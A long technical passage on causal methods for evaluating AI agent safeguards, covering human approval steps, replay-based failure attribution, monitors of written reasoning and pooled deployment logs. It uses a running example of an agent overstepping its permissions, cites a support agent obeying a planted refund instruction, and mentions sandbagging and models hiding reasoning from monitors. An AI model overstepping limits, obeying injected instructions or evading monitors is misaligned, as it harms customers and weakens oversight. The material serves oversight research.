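A proxy is a recorded variable that carries imperfect information about a hidden one. *Identifying Causal Effects With Proxy Variables of an Unmeasured Confounder* (Miao, Geng and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2016) shows that two suitable proxies can be enough to recover an effect, even if their accuracy is unknown.

In the running example, let G mean that the customer marked the request as sensitive, and H that the task involves many external systems. The method requires the following:

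- Given R, the two proxies are independent of each other.
- G may be related to approval, but is independent of overstepping given R and A.
- H may affect overstepping, but is independent of approval given R.
- G and H are associated among sessions with the same approval setting.

The operator can check only the last of these. Suppose customers mark 80% of risky requests and 40% of ordinary ones, and that 70% of risky tasks and 20% of ordinary ones involve many systems. For simplicity, neither proxy has an effect of its own. The logs then show:

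| | Share with many systems | Risk of T |
|---|---|---|
| Approval on, marked | 64.4% | 5.44% |
| Approval on, not marked | 48.6% | 3.86% |
| Approval off, marked | 36.7% | 4.67% |
| Approval off, not marked | 23.8% | 2.62% |

Among sessions with approval, the risk rises by 0.1 percentage points for each percentage point increase in the share of tasks that involve many systems. Across all sessions, this share is 45%, and extending the line to 45% gives a risk of 3.5%. Among sessions without approval, the slope is 0.16, and the line gives a risk of 6.0% at 45%. The difference is again −2.5 percentage points. The calculation is exact because R has only two values, so the risk and the share both vary linearly with the proportion of risky tasks.

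Ordinary adjustment for both proxies, G and H, would not work. Approval would still appear to raise the risk by 0.3 points, because sessions with the same values of G and H differ in riskiness.

An invalid proxy can also bias the estimate. Suppose the agent sees the customer's mark and becomes more careful, which lowers its risk by 0.5 points in marked sessions. The estimated effect is then −1.6 instead of −2.5. *Adaptive Proximal Causal Inference with Some Invalid Proxies* (2025) reports that existing methods can be severely biased if even one proxy is invalid, and derives conditions under which an analyst with many proxies can tolerate some invalid ones.

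If R has more than two levels, each proxy needs at least as many levels as R. For a continuous hidden cause, the straight line becomes an integral equation, which is hard to solve reliably from limited data. *Proximal Balancing for Causal Effect Estimation under Unmeasured Confounding* (Jung, 2026) proposes a method, PROBE, that avoids this equation. PROBE learns a summary of the recorded variables and proxies that makes the treated and untreated groups comparable, then adjusts for that summary. The analyst doesn't have to decide which proxy plays which role. Miao and colleagues show that with only one proxy, or with proxies that have too few levels, an analyst can sometimes still test whether the treatment has any effect.

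Operators of AI agents have plenty of text to build proxies from. Chen, Bhattacharya and Keith (2024), in *Proximal Causal Inference with Text Data*, used language models to infer two proxies for a hidden medical condition from patients' notes. They warn against using text written after the treatment, because it may reflect the treatment or its outcome. They also warn against inferring both proxies from the same piece of text, because the proxies would share its quirks and so would not be independent given the hidden cause. In theory one language model can infer both proxies from separate texts, but the experiments on clinical notes required two different models.

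They also propose a warning check based on the odds ratio between the two proxies. In tests on synthetic data and on real clinical notes with simulated elements, estimates that passed had low bias, while those that failed were often biased.

An AI agent acts on the user's request, which makes the request harder to use as a source of proxies than a clinical note. A proxy inferred from the request could serve as H, as long as staff do not use the request to decide on approval. G would have to come from text that the agent never sees, such as notes an account manager wrote before the session.

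### Bounds without further assumptions

Without a usable mediator, instrument or pair of proxies, the operator can still calculate limits on the effect. Approval was on in half of all sessions, and 5.0% of those contained a violation, so sessions with both make up 2.5% of the total. The other half had approval off, and the logs don't show what would have happened in them with approval on. Between none and all of them might have contained a violation, so

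2.5% ≤ P(T | do(A = on)) ≤ 2.5% + 50% = 52.5%

Sessions with a violation and no approval make up ½ · 3.6% = 1.8% of the total, which gives

1.8% ≤ P(T | do(A = off)) ≤ 1.8% + 50% = 51.8%

The smallest possible effect of approval is therefore 2.5 − 51.8 = −49.3 percentage points, and the largest is 52.5 − 1.8 = +50.7. For a yes-or-no treatment and outcome, the range is always 100 points wide and includes zero, so these bounds alone can never show whether approval helps.

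A valid instrument narrows the bounds. Under the compliance rule, 3.0% of sessions have both approval and a violation, and 35% have approval off, so if approval were on everywhere, the violation risk would be between 3.0% and 38.0%. Without the rule, 2.7% of sessions have a violation and no approval, and 35% have approval on, so if approval were off everywhere, the risk would be between 2.7% and 37.7%. The effect is therefore between −34.7 and +35.3 percentage points. This range also shows why the ID algorithm fails even when C is recorded. Only the further condition on how R and C combine reduces the range to a single value.

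Modest assumptions can narrow the range of possible effects more than the instrument does by itself. If the operator is confident that the sessions with approval off would have had a risk of at most 10% with it on, and that the sessions with approval on would have had a risk of at most 10% with it off, each unknown half contributes at most 5 points instead of 50. The effect then lies between −4.3 and +5.7 points. The operator may also know that staff choose approval for the riskier sessions, so that those sessions would have been at least as risky as the others under either setting. In that case, the risk with approval on everywhere is at most the observed 5.0%, and the risk with approval off everywhere is at least the observed 3.6%, so the effect is at most +1.4 points. The range still includes zero, but it rules out a large harm from approval.

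### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

Sensitivity analysis asks how strong a hidden cause would have to be to explain an observed association. In the running example, the observed risk ratio is 5.0 ÷ 3.6 = 1.39. Ding and VanderWeele, in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions* (2015), describe a hidden cause by two numbers. One is how many times more common some level of the hidden cause is in one treatment group than in the other. The other is the largest factor by which the hidden cause multiplies the risk at a fixed treatment setting. Calling these numbers a and b, they define a bounding factor:

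a · b ÷ (a + b − 1)

The true risk ratio cannot be smaller than the observed ratio divided by this factor, or larger than the observed ratio multiplied by it. The lower limit uses the value of a for levels that are more common with approval, and the upper limit uses the value for levels that are more common without it. The table assumes that the two values are equal:

| a | b | Bounding factor | True risk ratio lies between |
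|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.13 | 1.23 and 1.56 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.33 | 1.04 and 1.85 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.80 | 0.77 and 2.50 |
| 4 | 6 | 2.67 | 0.52 and 3.70 |

The last row describes R. Risky tasks make up 80% of sessions with approval and 20% of those without, so a is 4. Riskiness multiplies the risk by five without approval and by six with it, and the calculation uses the larger figure. The true ratio is 3.5 ÷ 6.0 = 0.58, which is within the limits.

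The E-value condenses this into one number. It is the value that a and b would both need to reach, if they were equal, for the true ratio to be 1:

E-value = 1.39 + √(1.39 · 0.39) ≈ 2.1

R exceeds this on both counts, so it is strong enough to explain all of the apparent harm of approval. A hidden cause can also be weaker on one count if it is stronger on the other. If a were only 1.5, b would have to be at least 6.25.

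As *Outcome-wide longitudinal designs for causal inference* (2018) notes, the E-value is always larger than the observed ratio, so a value above 2 is less reassuring than it may sound. For comparison, *Inverse Confounding Analysis* (2026) discusses an observed ratio of 3.9, which has an E-value of about 7.3. Confounding by smoking was not strong enough to explain that association.

An E-value doesn't show whether a hidden cause of the required strength exists. The operator could partly check this with little effort by having someone rate the riskiness of 50 sessions with approval and 50 without. A split of 80% to 20% would be obvious even in a sample this small. Estimating b is harder because it requires enough violations of both kinds.

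### Predicting an AI system's choices in a new setting

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) extends bounds of this kind, which it traces to work by Robins and Manski around 1990, to an AI agent's choices in settings where nobody has observed it. The paper assumes that the agent acts as if it had an internal causal model of the world and chose whatever that model predicts will give the best result. It also assumes that the agent is "grounded", meaning that its model correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the environment where people have observed it. The observer knows how each decision turned out, on a scale from 0 to 1, but cannot see the agent's model.

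Under the main theorem, if someone fixes certain variables at known values in a new environment, an observer can rule out a decision if and only if some other decision is better under every internal model that fits the past data. In the simplest case, the other decision's worst possible result must be better than the first decision's best possible result.

In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, and the patient's outcome also depends on blood pressure. In past data, 40% of patients had blood pressure at level 1. Under treatment 1, 40% of all patients had both blood pressure at that level and a good outcome, compared with 20% under treatment 0. The system will now advise patients who take another drug that fixes their blood pressure at level 1.

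Past data do not show how the other 60% of patients would respond at that level. Treatment 1 could therefore succeed in 40% to 100% of cases, and treatment 0 in 20% to 80%. Bellot and colleagues construct two models that fit the past data perfectly. In the first, treatment 1 succeeds in 80% of cases and treatment 0 in 20%. In the second, treatment 1 succeeds in 40% and treatment 0 in 80%. A system with the first model would choose treatment 1, and a system with the second would choose treatment 0, so the observer cannot rule out either choice.

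The theorem implies that the new condition must have been common in the past. Suppose a company plans to give write permission to all its office agents. In past sessions with write permission, the agent earned a full reward 90% of the time when it stayed in scope and 20% of the time when it overstepped. If permission was on in a share p of sessions under either choice, an observer can rule out overstepping only if 0.9p + 0.8p > 1, so p must exceed about 59%. In the running example, p is 50%, so even this large difference in reward is not enough. The requirement is strict because the bounds allow for a hidden cause that affects both permission and reward.

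The bounds tighten if the observer sees the agent in several environments or knows that nothing hidden confounds the relevant variables. Bellot and colleagues prove that no decision can be ruled out if the observer knows only that some mechanism will change, without knowing how. Data on the new population help somewhat, but Bellot and colleagues' bound for that case may fail to rule out alternatives even when the agent's decision is predictable.

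Weaker assumptions widen the bounds. In the medical example, treatment 1 could be as much as 40 points worse than treatment 0 according to the system's model. If that model may differ slightly from reality, the figure rises to 55 points. It rises to 64 points if the system pursues a proxy for health that is positive in at least 90% of cases with a good outcome. If the observer knows nothing about how the agent's real goal relates to the measured one, past behaviour sets no limit. Bellot and colleagues support these results with proofs and small worked examples. To apply the results to a deployed agent, an operator would need a reason to believe the agent's goal is close to the outcome in the logs.

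## Randomised tests and replayed runs

The methods described so far rely on whatever approval settings staff happened to choose. An operator who controls the software can instead choose the settings at random, which stops hidden causes from influencing the choice without anyone having to record them.

### Assigning approval by lottery

In the running example, staff switch approval (A) on more often for risky tasks, and nobody logs the riskiness (R). Suppose the software instead switches approval on in a random half of sessions, regardless of the task, the staff and the compliance rule. The mechanism P(A | C, R) becomes ½, which removes the arrows into A from C, R and any hidden cause that nobody has thought of. R still affects overstepping (T), but apart from chance, half of the tasks in each group are now risky. Comparing the groups therefore gives the true risks of overstepping, 3.5% with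 approval and 6.0% without.

Randomised tests are easier to run on software than in medicine. An operator can turn a safeguard on or off separately for each session and may learn the outcome within days. *AI as an intervention* makes a similar point about hospitals, where AI tools can give feedback on patient outcomes sooner than drugs do. An operator can also restart an agent's run from a saved state, whereas a doctor cannot treat the same patient twice from the same starting point.

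A trial of the approval step could work as follows:

1. Define the outcome, the sample size and any rule for stopping early before the trial starts. Exclude sessions in which nobody could undo a violation.
2. At the start of each session, draw the approval setting at random and log the draw.
3. Establish T for every session, or for a random sample, using investigators who do not know the setting.
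4. Compare sessions by the setting drawn, even if staff overrode it.

The last step matters because overrides make the setting depend on R again. Suppose staff switch approval on in 30% of the risky sessions that the lottery had left without it. Comparing sessions by the draw gives risks of 3.5% for those assigned approval and 5.4% for the rest, a difference of 1.9 percentage points. This is smaller than the true effect of approval, 2.5 points, but it correctly measures the effect of the assignment. Comparing sessions by their actual setting gives 1.5 points, because the group with approval now contains a larger share of risky tasks. The operator can also use the draw as an instrument, which gives 2.2 points, the average effect in the sessions where the draw determined the setting.

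A trial that randomly assigns half of sessions to require approval may overstate what approval would achieve if every session required it, because reviewers with half as many sessions may read each one more carefully. Randomising by company instead of by session would avoid much of this problem but would require more data.

### How many sessions the trial needs

With risks p₁ and p₀, the approximate number of sessions in each group is

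n = (z₁ + z₂)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)] ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

Here z₁ depends on the accepted rate of false positives and z₂ on the accepted chance of missing a real effect. For rates of 5% (two-sided) and 10%, they are 1.96 and 1.28. To distinguish 6.0% from 3.5%, the operator needs:

| False positive rate | Chance of missing the effect | Sessions per group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 1,133 | 2,266 |
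| 5% | 10% | 1,516 | 3,032 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 3,017 | 6,034 |

Measuring the effect at four standard errors, the standard used earlier, would take about 4,600 sessions. Adjusting for auditors' ratings of riskiness took 7,600, and using the compliance rule as an instrument took 47,000.

Smaller effects take many more sessions to detect. If approval lowered the risk only to 4.75%, half the original effect, the trial in the second row would need about 13,700 sessions. The trial also needs more sessions if the lottery assigns whole companies, because sessions from the same company tend to resemble each other. With 100 sessions per company and a correlation of 0.02 between sessions in the same company, the operator has to multiply the sample by 1 + 99 · 0.02, or about three. For the original effect, the trial would then need about 9,000 sessions from 90 companies.

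### The cost of withholding a safeguard

Half of the trial's 3,032 sessions run without approval, and those sessions contain about 38 more violations than they would with it. Compared with current practice, the trial adds only about 14 violations, because staff already leave approval off in half of all sessions. If the company switches approval on everywhere because of the result, the risk of a violation falls from 4.3% to 3.5% per session, which offsets the 14 added violations within about 1,700 sessions.

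This calculation counts all violations equally, regardless of who suffers them. Customers whose records an agent changes may never have agreed to the trial. Withholding approval is easier to defend when the evidence is unclear, as it is when approval appears harmful in the logs, than when the operator already has good reason to believe that approval works.

Two other designs expose fewer people to harm. In the first, the lottery would switch approval off in only one session in five. The trial would then need 5,450 sessions, but only 1,090 would run without approval, with about 27 extra violations instead of 38.

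Alternatively, the lottery could only add approval, so that nobody would lose a safeguard they would otherwise have had. Staff would make their usual choice, and the software would then switch approval on in a random half of the sessions they had left without it. In the example, approval would lower the risk in those sessions from 3.6% to 2.0%, and the operator would need about 4,460 sessions that staff had left without approval. This trial would not measure approval's effect in the sessions that already have it, but a company deciding whether to extend approval does not need to know that.

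### Replaying a run from a saved state

A trial measures an average effect, but an engineer investigating a single violation wants to know which step of the run led to it. Finding that step is called failure attribution, which *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes as a distinct and rapidly growing research area for systems of several agents. Reading the log is not enough, because even the best language model judges pick the right step only about 14% of the time on Who&When, a benchmark for this task, according to *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026).

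Shah's method, CAR, intervenes on the run instead. For each step, it uses a record of the exact state the agent acted from, what the agent did, and what its tools returned. To test a step, CAR does the following:

1. Restore the state just before the step, keeping all earlier actions as they were.
2. Change one thing. CAR can redraw the action from the same model, force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the history, or swap the model from that point on.
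3. Let the agent continue to the end, and repeat this many times.
4. Compare the share of bad outcomes with the original run and calculate a confidence interval.

Shah's example is a customer support agent that receives a message with a planted instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, calls the refund tool and writes a polite confirmation. Suppose an engineer redraws each step 100 times, with these invented results:

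| Step redrawn | Reruns that end in a refund |
|---|---|
| Look up the order | 20 |
| Decide to refund | 20 |
| Call the refund tool | 100 |
| Write the confirmation | 100 |

Redrawing the lookup seems to help as much as redrawing the decision, but only because the agent then also makes the decision again. CAR therefore selects the latest step at which a redraw still has a detectable effect, which Shah calls the point of commitment. In this example, that step is the decision, not the tool call that carried it out.

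The step that the rule selects depends on what counts as a detectable effect. If redrawing the tool call prevented the refund in 1% of cases, 100 reruns would probably not reveal the effect, but 10,000 would. With 10,000 reruns, the rule would select the tool call, although redrawing the decision prevents 80% of refunds. An engineer should therefore look at the size of each effect as well as the step that CAR selects.

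When a failure occurs only if two steps both go wrong, testing them one at a time counts the same failure twice. For such cases, CAR divides responsibility among steps by estimating Shapley values, which were used earlier to divide a change in risk among mechanisms. Shah tested this on an artificial system that failed only if two steps both failed. The published total effect of 0.91 implies that a redrawn step failed 30% of the time, since 1 − 0.3² = 0.91. By symmetry, each step's share should be 0.455. CAR estimated 0.44 and 0.45, and almost zero for an irrelevant third step. In another artificial system with three steps, CAR correctly identified the one that mattered.

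These tests show that CAR's calculations work when the causes are known. Shah reports no comparable test on real agent failures and no score on Who&When.

### Correcting steps instead of redrawing them

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a better action at some step would have made a failed run succeed. For each step, a language model proposes three small corrections. CausalFlow substitutes each one, recomputes the later steps, and marks the original step as responsible if any correction makes the run succeed. It then keeps the successful correction that changes the text least.

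| Benchmark | Failed runs | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 330 | 173 (52%) |
| MBPP (programming) | 488 | 201 (41%) |
| SealQA Hard (questions that need web searches) | 146 | 32 (22%) |
| MedBrowseComp (medical browsing) | 335 | 149 (44%) |
| All | 1,299 | 555 (43%) |

The overall repair rate is less impressive than it looks. On the two browsing benchmarks, CausalFlow had a language model predict whether each corrected run would succeed instead of rerunning it. After manually auditing 30 repairs from each benchmark, Bonagiri and colleagues lowered the repair rates to 19.9% for SealQA Hard and 38.4% for MedBrowseComp. The model that proposed corrections also saw the right answer, though it was told not to use it directly. When the answer was removed, the repair rate on SealQA Hard fell by 21 percentage points, which would eliminate nearly all the repairs there if this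 rate is comparable to the audited one. The rate fell by 6 points on MedBrowseComp and did not fall on the other two benchmarks.

On GSM8K, the method's logging required the agent to write its work as separate, labelled steps, which cut its accuracy from 88.1% to 75.0%, and the method's repairs only brought it back to 88.1%. The MBPP figures contain an error, because 523 successes and 488 failures add up to 1,011 tasks, not the stated 947.

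A successful repair also does not prove that the original step caused the failure. Suppose rerunning the agent from some step, with no correction, would succeed 20% of the time. At least one of three useless corrections would then succeed 49% of the time. CAR's redraws measure this background rate, but CausalFlow's score does not subtract it. Bonagiri and colleagues also define the precision of their attributions as the share of marked steps that have a successful correction, which is nearly the same as the rule for marking them.

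*From Anomalies to Failures* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that analyses the log of a failed run without rerunning it. The system draws a graph of how errors led to the failure and estimates whether fixing each error would have prevented the failure. AI agents produced the reference graphs for 100 failed runs, and these graphs scored 71.5 for similarity to graphs curated by human experts. The score is evidence that the reference graphs resemble experts' readings of the logs, but only a rerun can test whether fixing a step would have changed the outcome.

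### What a replay cannot reproduce

A replay can restore the agent's messages but not always the state of the systems it acted on. If the agent has emailed a customer or changed a shared record, running it again could send a second email or start from the changed record. Shah's demonstrations therefore use simulated tools and leave real tools with side effects out of scope. An operator could build a copy of the customer's systems, but a copy that omits something the agent relied on could give the wrong result.

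Reruns also vary by chance. Shah notes that hosted models can give different answers even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness, because the arithmetic depends on which other requests the server is processing. Users cannot set the temperature on some frontier models. CAR therefore reports how often a replayed action matches the recorded one. A local model that handles one request at a time with a fixed random seed replayed exactly.

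Testing every step of a 50-step run with 100 reruns per step takes 5,000 partial runs, or about as much computation as 2,500 full runs. An engineer could reduce this by testing only the steps that seem important, but might leave out the one that matters.

Replay could in principle measure the effect of approval too, but it is better suited to software safeguards, such as a permission check. Restarting the same session with approval on and then off keeps the task the same, so R cannot bias the comparison. However, it does not reset the human reviewer. A reviewer who has already seen the agent's plan will not judge it afresh, and one who knows that the session is a replay may be less careful. Replacing the reviewer with a model would test a different safeguard.

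### Bounds for monitors of written reasoning

Controlled interventions can test the monitor as well as the agent. Many models write out a chain of thought before they act, and a monitor can read this reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced tests of how well this works. In its intervention tests, researchers run a model many times on the same problem, with and without an added element such as a hint at the answer. They check whether the monitor can tell from the reasoning that the hint influenced the result.

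A model may give the hinted answer for reasons other than the hint. In *Learning to Be Monitored*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore define causal recall as the share of intervention-caused outcomes that the monitor detects. No single run shows the outcome both with and without the intervention, so they calculate bounds on causal recall.

Suppose an instruction to hurry makes the office agent overstep in 40% of runs, compared with 10% without it, and the monitor detects the instruction's influence in 60% of the runs that overstep. In 100 runs with the instruction, 40 overstep and the monitor flags 24 of them. At most 10 of the 40 would have overstepped anyway, so the instruction caused at least 30. If the monitor flagged all 10 of the others, it caught only 14 of the 30, or 47%. If it flagged none of them, it caught 24, or 80%. In general, with outcome rates p₁ and p₀ and a detection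 rate d,

(d + s − 1) ÷ s ≤ causal recall ≤ d ÷ s, where s = (p₁ − p₀) ÷ p₁

A limit below 0 is set to 0, and a limit above 1 is set to 1. The bounds assume that the two sets of runs differ only in the intervention, with the same model, settings, monitor and distribution of random variation. They also assume that p₁ exceeds p₀. The bounds hold even if the intervention prevents the outcome in some runs. If the outcome never occurs without the intervention, the two limits are equal.

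Otherwise, more runs of the same kind will not show which value between the limits is correct. Fu and colleagues prove that every value in that range is compatible with the two sets of results. Pairing runs that use the same random seed does not solve the problem either, because they may not repeat the same underlying random events.

OpenAI's tests already used the upper limit as their measure, so they can overstate how often a monitor detects real influence. Fu and colleagues report that OpenAI researchers published equivalent bounds on 20 October 2026.

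Fu and colleagues then used three methods to train three models to explain in their reasoning how interventions influenced them, and tested each trained model with three monitors on 12 tasks. They calculated lower and upper scores by multiplying each limit by the share of runs without the target outcome that the monitor left unflagged. After training, the upper score rose in all 27 combinations of model, method and monitor, and the lower score rose in 26. The largest improvement was for Mistral Small 3.2, whose range rose from 36.6–45.8 to 61.6–76.3.

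The true value may not have risen even when both scores did, because it could have moved from the top of the old range to the bottom of the new one. Comparing the published ranges shows that the new lower score exceeded the old upper score in 14 of the 27 combinations, four of them by less than one point. Those 14 are better evidence of improvement, but they are still subject to sampling error and concern the combined score, not causal recall alone. Fu and colleagues did not test models that were trying to hide their reasoning from the monitor.

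Sampling error can be large in these tests. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, note that an intervention with no effect will appear to have a positive one about half the time. They now run each problem 30 times with the intervention and 30 times without, use 60% of the runs to select problems with a clear effect, and calculate the score from the other 40%. With their earlier method, a model had seemed to become harder to monitor for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) during training. With the new filter, too few problems showed a clear effect late in training to report a score.

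Fu and colleagues used eight runs of each kind per problem and required only that the measured p₁ exceed p₀. If an outcome occurs half the time with or without the intervention, the intervention would still pass that check 40% of the time.

### Monitoring when alerts change outcomes

A monitor's predictions can look wrong once people act on them. Suppose a monitor correctly predicts that, with approval switched off, each of 1,000 sessions has a 10% risk of overstepping. Staff respond by switching approval on, and only 60 sessions contain a violation instead of 100, so the monitor seems to have exaggerated the risk.

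*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) studies this problem for an algorithm that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital unexpectedly within 30 days. Clinicians see the prediction and decide whether to schedule a follow-up appointment.

Feng and colleagues compare three things that a hospital could monitor, using either ordinary records or data from patients whose follow-up was chosen at random:

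| What the hospital monitors | Assumptions with ordinary records | Assumptions with randomised follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| How often high-risk and low-risk predictions come true on average | Overlap and no hidden confounders | Overlap, which the lottery can ensure |
| The same, within chosen groups of patients | Overlap and no hidden confounders | Overlap, which the lottery can ensure |
| Whether predicted risks are too extreme for any group | No hidden confounders | None |

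The first two methods use the weighting method described earlier, which requires the probability of each treatment. The hospital has to estimate these probabilities in a preliminary study if it uses ordinary records, but it knows them if a lottery assigns the treatments. The third method compares predictions directly with outcomes under the treatment received, so it needs no weights. All the methods add up the discrepancies over time and raise an alarm when the sum since any earlier date becomes too large.

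Feng and colleagues simulated 12 kinds of deterioration, varying its size, the patients affected and whether it occurred with or without follow-up. Monitoring that ignored the effect of treatment gave erratic results. It was sometimes the fastest to raise an alarm, partly because predictions seemed to become less accurate as soon as clinicians started using them. Among the methods that allowed for treatment, checking for overly extreme predictions consistently detected deterioration best.

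Randomising follow-up sped up detection when the deterioration affected patients who received follow-up, but slowed detection when it affected patients who did not, because clinicians left more patients without follow-up than random assignment did. The check on extreme predictions performed about equally well on randomised data and ordinary records. Feng and colleagues conclude that this check with ordinary records is a reasonable choice for the hospital.

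That conclusion assumes there are no hidden confounders, which was true in their simulations but not in the running example. *When Predictions Shape Reality (2026)*, a review of such feedback effects, also notes that causal monitoring relies on the model's effect being identifiable. The design of a lottery guarantees that the effect is identifiable.

*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* later extended the approach by separating a model's effect on treatment from the treatment's effect on patients. In four simulated situations, including one in which a hospital introduces another predictive tool at the same time, the method recovered the model's true accuracy despite severe bias in the observed figures. Feng and Fan Xia, a co-author of the 2023 study, have also helped develop a framework for monitoring how people edit AI-written medical notes. UCSF's *Who We Are*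 lists the framework among its monitoring team's work.

An operator can also repeat a randomised test, since the effect of alerts may change over time. *Actions Have Consequences (2026)* proposes a test of whether predictions change outcomes and suggests setting aside a batch of cases for it at regular intervals. For the approval step, an operator with 1,000 sessions a day could instead randomise 5% of them continuously. Collecting the 3,032 sessions for the trial would take about two months, so the operator might miss a change in the effect of approval that lasted only a few weeks.

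## Monitoring many deployments that share hidden causes

A single deployment often produces too few violations for the tests and trials described so far. A supplier that can see thousands of deployments could combine their logs, and differences between deployments can reveal hidden causes that a single log would not show. But deployments that run the same model may fail together, so 1,000 of them can provide far less information than 1,000 independent systems.

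### What pooling requires

Combining logs helps to estimate a mechanism only if that mechanism is the same everywhere, or nearly so. With e standing for a deployment, the original running example might become:

P_e(C) · P_e(D) · P_e(N) · P_e(A | C) · P_e(W | D) · P(T | A, W) · P(L | T, N)

The factors marked e are local, because each company has its own rules, permissions, approval habits and network. The last two factors are common to all deployments as long as the supplier gives every company the same model version, instructions, tools and logger. The operator can check this by running the earlier mechanism test across deployments instead of across periods.

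Mechanisms that differ slightly allow a compromise. Suppose the risk with write permission and no approval averages 4%, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point between deployments. A new customer has four violations in 50 such sessions, or 8%. The best estimate for this customer gives its own rate a weight of

τ² ÷ (τ² + s²)

where τ is the standard deviation between deployments and s is the standard error of the customer's own rate, here 2.8 points. The weight is 0.12, so the estimate is 4.5%. If the customer had the same rate in 5,000 sessions, the weight would be 0.93 and the estimate 7.7%.

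The combined log should always record which deployment a session came from. Suppose each company gives its agent either only risky tasks or only ordinary ones. With the earlier figures for riskiness (R), approval appears to raise the risk in the combined log but lowers it within each company. The company's name can therefore replace R, which nobody recorded. If companies mix risky and ordinary tasks, comparing sessions within a company no longer removes the confounding.

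### Finding causes from differences between deployments

More data of the same kind cannot separate causal explanations that predict the same distribution, as Ni (2026), in *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence*, points out. Data from deployments that differ sometimes can. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, introduced a method that relies on the stability of a target's mechanism when other parts of the system change:

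1. For every subset of the recorded variables, test whether the target's distribution given that subset is the same in all environments.
2. Keep the subsets that pass.
3. Return the variables that belong to every subset that passed.

Suppose deployments differ in how they assign approval, how freely they grant write permission and how often their networks fail. The subsets {A, W}, {A, W, C} and the whole blanket {A, W, L, N} pass. Every subset that omits A or W fails, so the method returns A and W, the two parents of T.

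The method can find a parent only if the deployments differ in a suitable way. If every company followed the same approval policy, {C, W} would pass too, because the compliance rule would predict approval equally well everywhere. W would then be the only variable in every passing subset. If the deployments are identical, the empty set passes and the method returns nothing.

Because of this caution, the method can return a false cause only if the test wrongly rejects the true set of parents. If each test has a 5% error rate, then at least 95% of the time, every variable the method returns is a true parent. The operator does not need to assume faithfulness or know what differs between deployments. But six variables already have 64 subsets, and 200 variables have far too many to test, so the operator would have to restrict the search to a learned blanket.

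Peters and colleagues developed the method mainly for linear models without hidden confounders. They illustrate it with experiments in which biologists disabled genes. One gene's activity varied more in the cells with disabled genes than in the others, but its distribution given a second gene's activity did not differ significantly between the two groups, so the second gene by itself passed the test.

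The target's mechanism must also be the same in every environment. If some companies run a newer model, P(T | A, W) differs between deployments and even the true parents fail the test. A hidden confounder can make them fail too, because the logged risk for given values of A and W also depends on the share of risky tasks, which may differ between companies. When no subset passes, the operator knows an assumption is wrong but not which one.

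### Treating the deployment as a variable

Joint causal inference (Mooij, Magliacane and Claassen, 2020) adds the environment to the graph as a variable. *Detecting Hidden Confounding In Observational Data Using Multiple Environments* (Karlsson and Krijthe, 2022) describes it as a way to apply standard causal discovery algorithms to data from several environments. An algorithm such as FCI can then run on the pooled log, with the added knowledge that nothing in a session determines which deployment it belongs to. PAG-RCA used the same technique to mark data as coming from before or during a failure.

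In the simplest case, the deployment (E) affects overstepping (T) only through approval (A). E and T are then independent given A unless a hidden cause links A and T, so E plays the same role as the compliance rule in the earlier test for a visible edge.

The drawback is that E must have no other effect on T. Companies also differ in their instructions, tools and tasks, and any of these could link E to T without confounding approval.

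### Comparing two sessions from the same deployment

Karlsson and Krijthe developed a test that allows the environment to affect every variable. It uses two sessions, i and j, from each deployment and checks whether approval in session j helps predict overstepping in session i, once approval in session i is known.

If there is no hidden confounder, approval in session j should not help predict overstepping in session i once session i's own approval setting is known, because it only gives information about the company's approval habits. A hidden confounder would matter because approval in session j could then also indicate how risky the company's tasks are.

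For example, suppose 20% of tasks are risky in half of the deployments and 80% in the other half. The approval policy and the agent's risks are the same as before. The risk of overstepping in session i is then:

| | Approval off in session j | Approval on in session j |
|---|---|---|
| Approval off in session i | 3.1% | 4.2% |
| Approval on in session i | 4.6% | 5.3% |

The difference along each row reveals R, although R is not in the log. If any common causes are recorded, the test also holds their values fixed in both sessions.

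The main assumption is that mechanisms vary independently across deployments. It fails if cautious companies require approval more often and also write stricter instructions for their agents. Approval in session j would then predict lower risk in session i, even if no hidden cause varied from session to session. The company's caution would still confound a comparison that pools companies, but comparing sessions within each company would remove that confounding.

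According to Karlsson and Krijthe, dependent mechanisms can cause false positives but not false negatives. A positive result therefore means hidden confounding, dependent mechanisms or both. A negative result is evidence against hidden confounding if the test has enough data and its other assumptions hold. One such assumption is that either the approval mechanism or the distribution of the hidden cause differs between deployments. The operator can look for such differences by checking whether approval rates vary.

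Each test uses one pair per deployment, so its sample size is the number of deployments. To use more sessions, Karlsson and Krijthe repeat the test with new pairs and combine the results by Fisher's method, which sums −2 times the logarithm of each p-value. Their procedure treats the repeated tests as independent, which is only approximately true because all pairs from one deployment share its mechanisms.

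The test is weak when violations are rare. In the example above, it would take about 17,000 deployments, with one pair from each, to detect R 80% of the time at a 5% significance level. With 1,000 deployments and 50 pairs from each, Fisher's method would detect R a little over half the time.

In simulations with yes-or-no treatments and outcomes, the test detected confounding more often as the confounder became stronger and as the number of environments grew. Karlsson and Krijthe also compared their test with a simpler one that checks whether the outcome depends on the environment once treatment is fixed. With 500 environments and no confounding, the simpler test gave more false positives as soon as the outcome's mechanism varied between environments, while the new test's false positive rate stayed at or below 5%.

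They then used records of twin births, with US states as the environments, and simulated the treatments and outcomes. Stronger confounding was easier to detect, but adjusting for more recorded variables reduced the detection rate. Combining more than 50 tests brought no clear benefit.

### Finding mechanisms that shift together

The pair test looks for a hidden cause of one treatment and one outcome. STRUBI, which Nanavati and colleagues introduced in June 2026, instead searches a whole causal graph for variables whose mechanisms change in the same environments:

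1. For each variable, test whether its mechanism differs between each pair of environments, and group together the environments where it is the same.
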